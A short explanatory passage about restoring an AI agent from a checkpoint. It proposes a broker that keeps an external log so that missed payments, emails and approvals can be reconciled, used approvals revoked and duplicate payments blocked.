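A broker can help here because its log is kept outside the agent's checkpoint, so restoring the agent leaves the log unchanged. After a restore, the wholesaler could compare the log with the checkpoint and list every payment, email and approval missing from the checkpoint. It could add that list to the restored conversation, much as AgentRewind adds its note, and cancel any approval the agent had already used. The broker should also block repeated payments, since an agent that has read the list may still pay Bob again.
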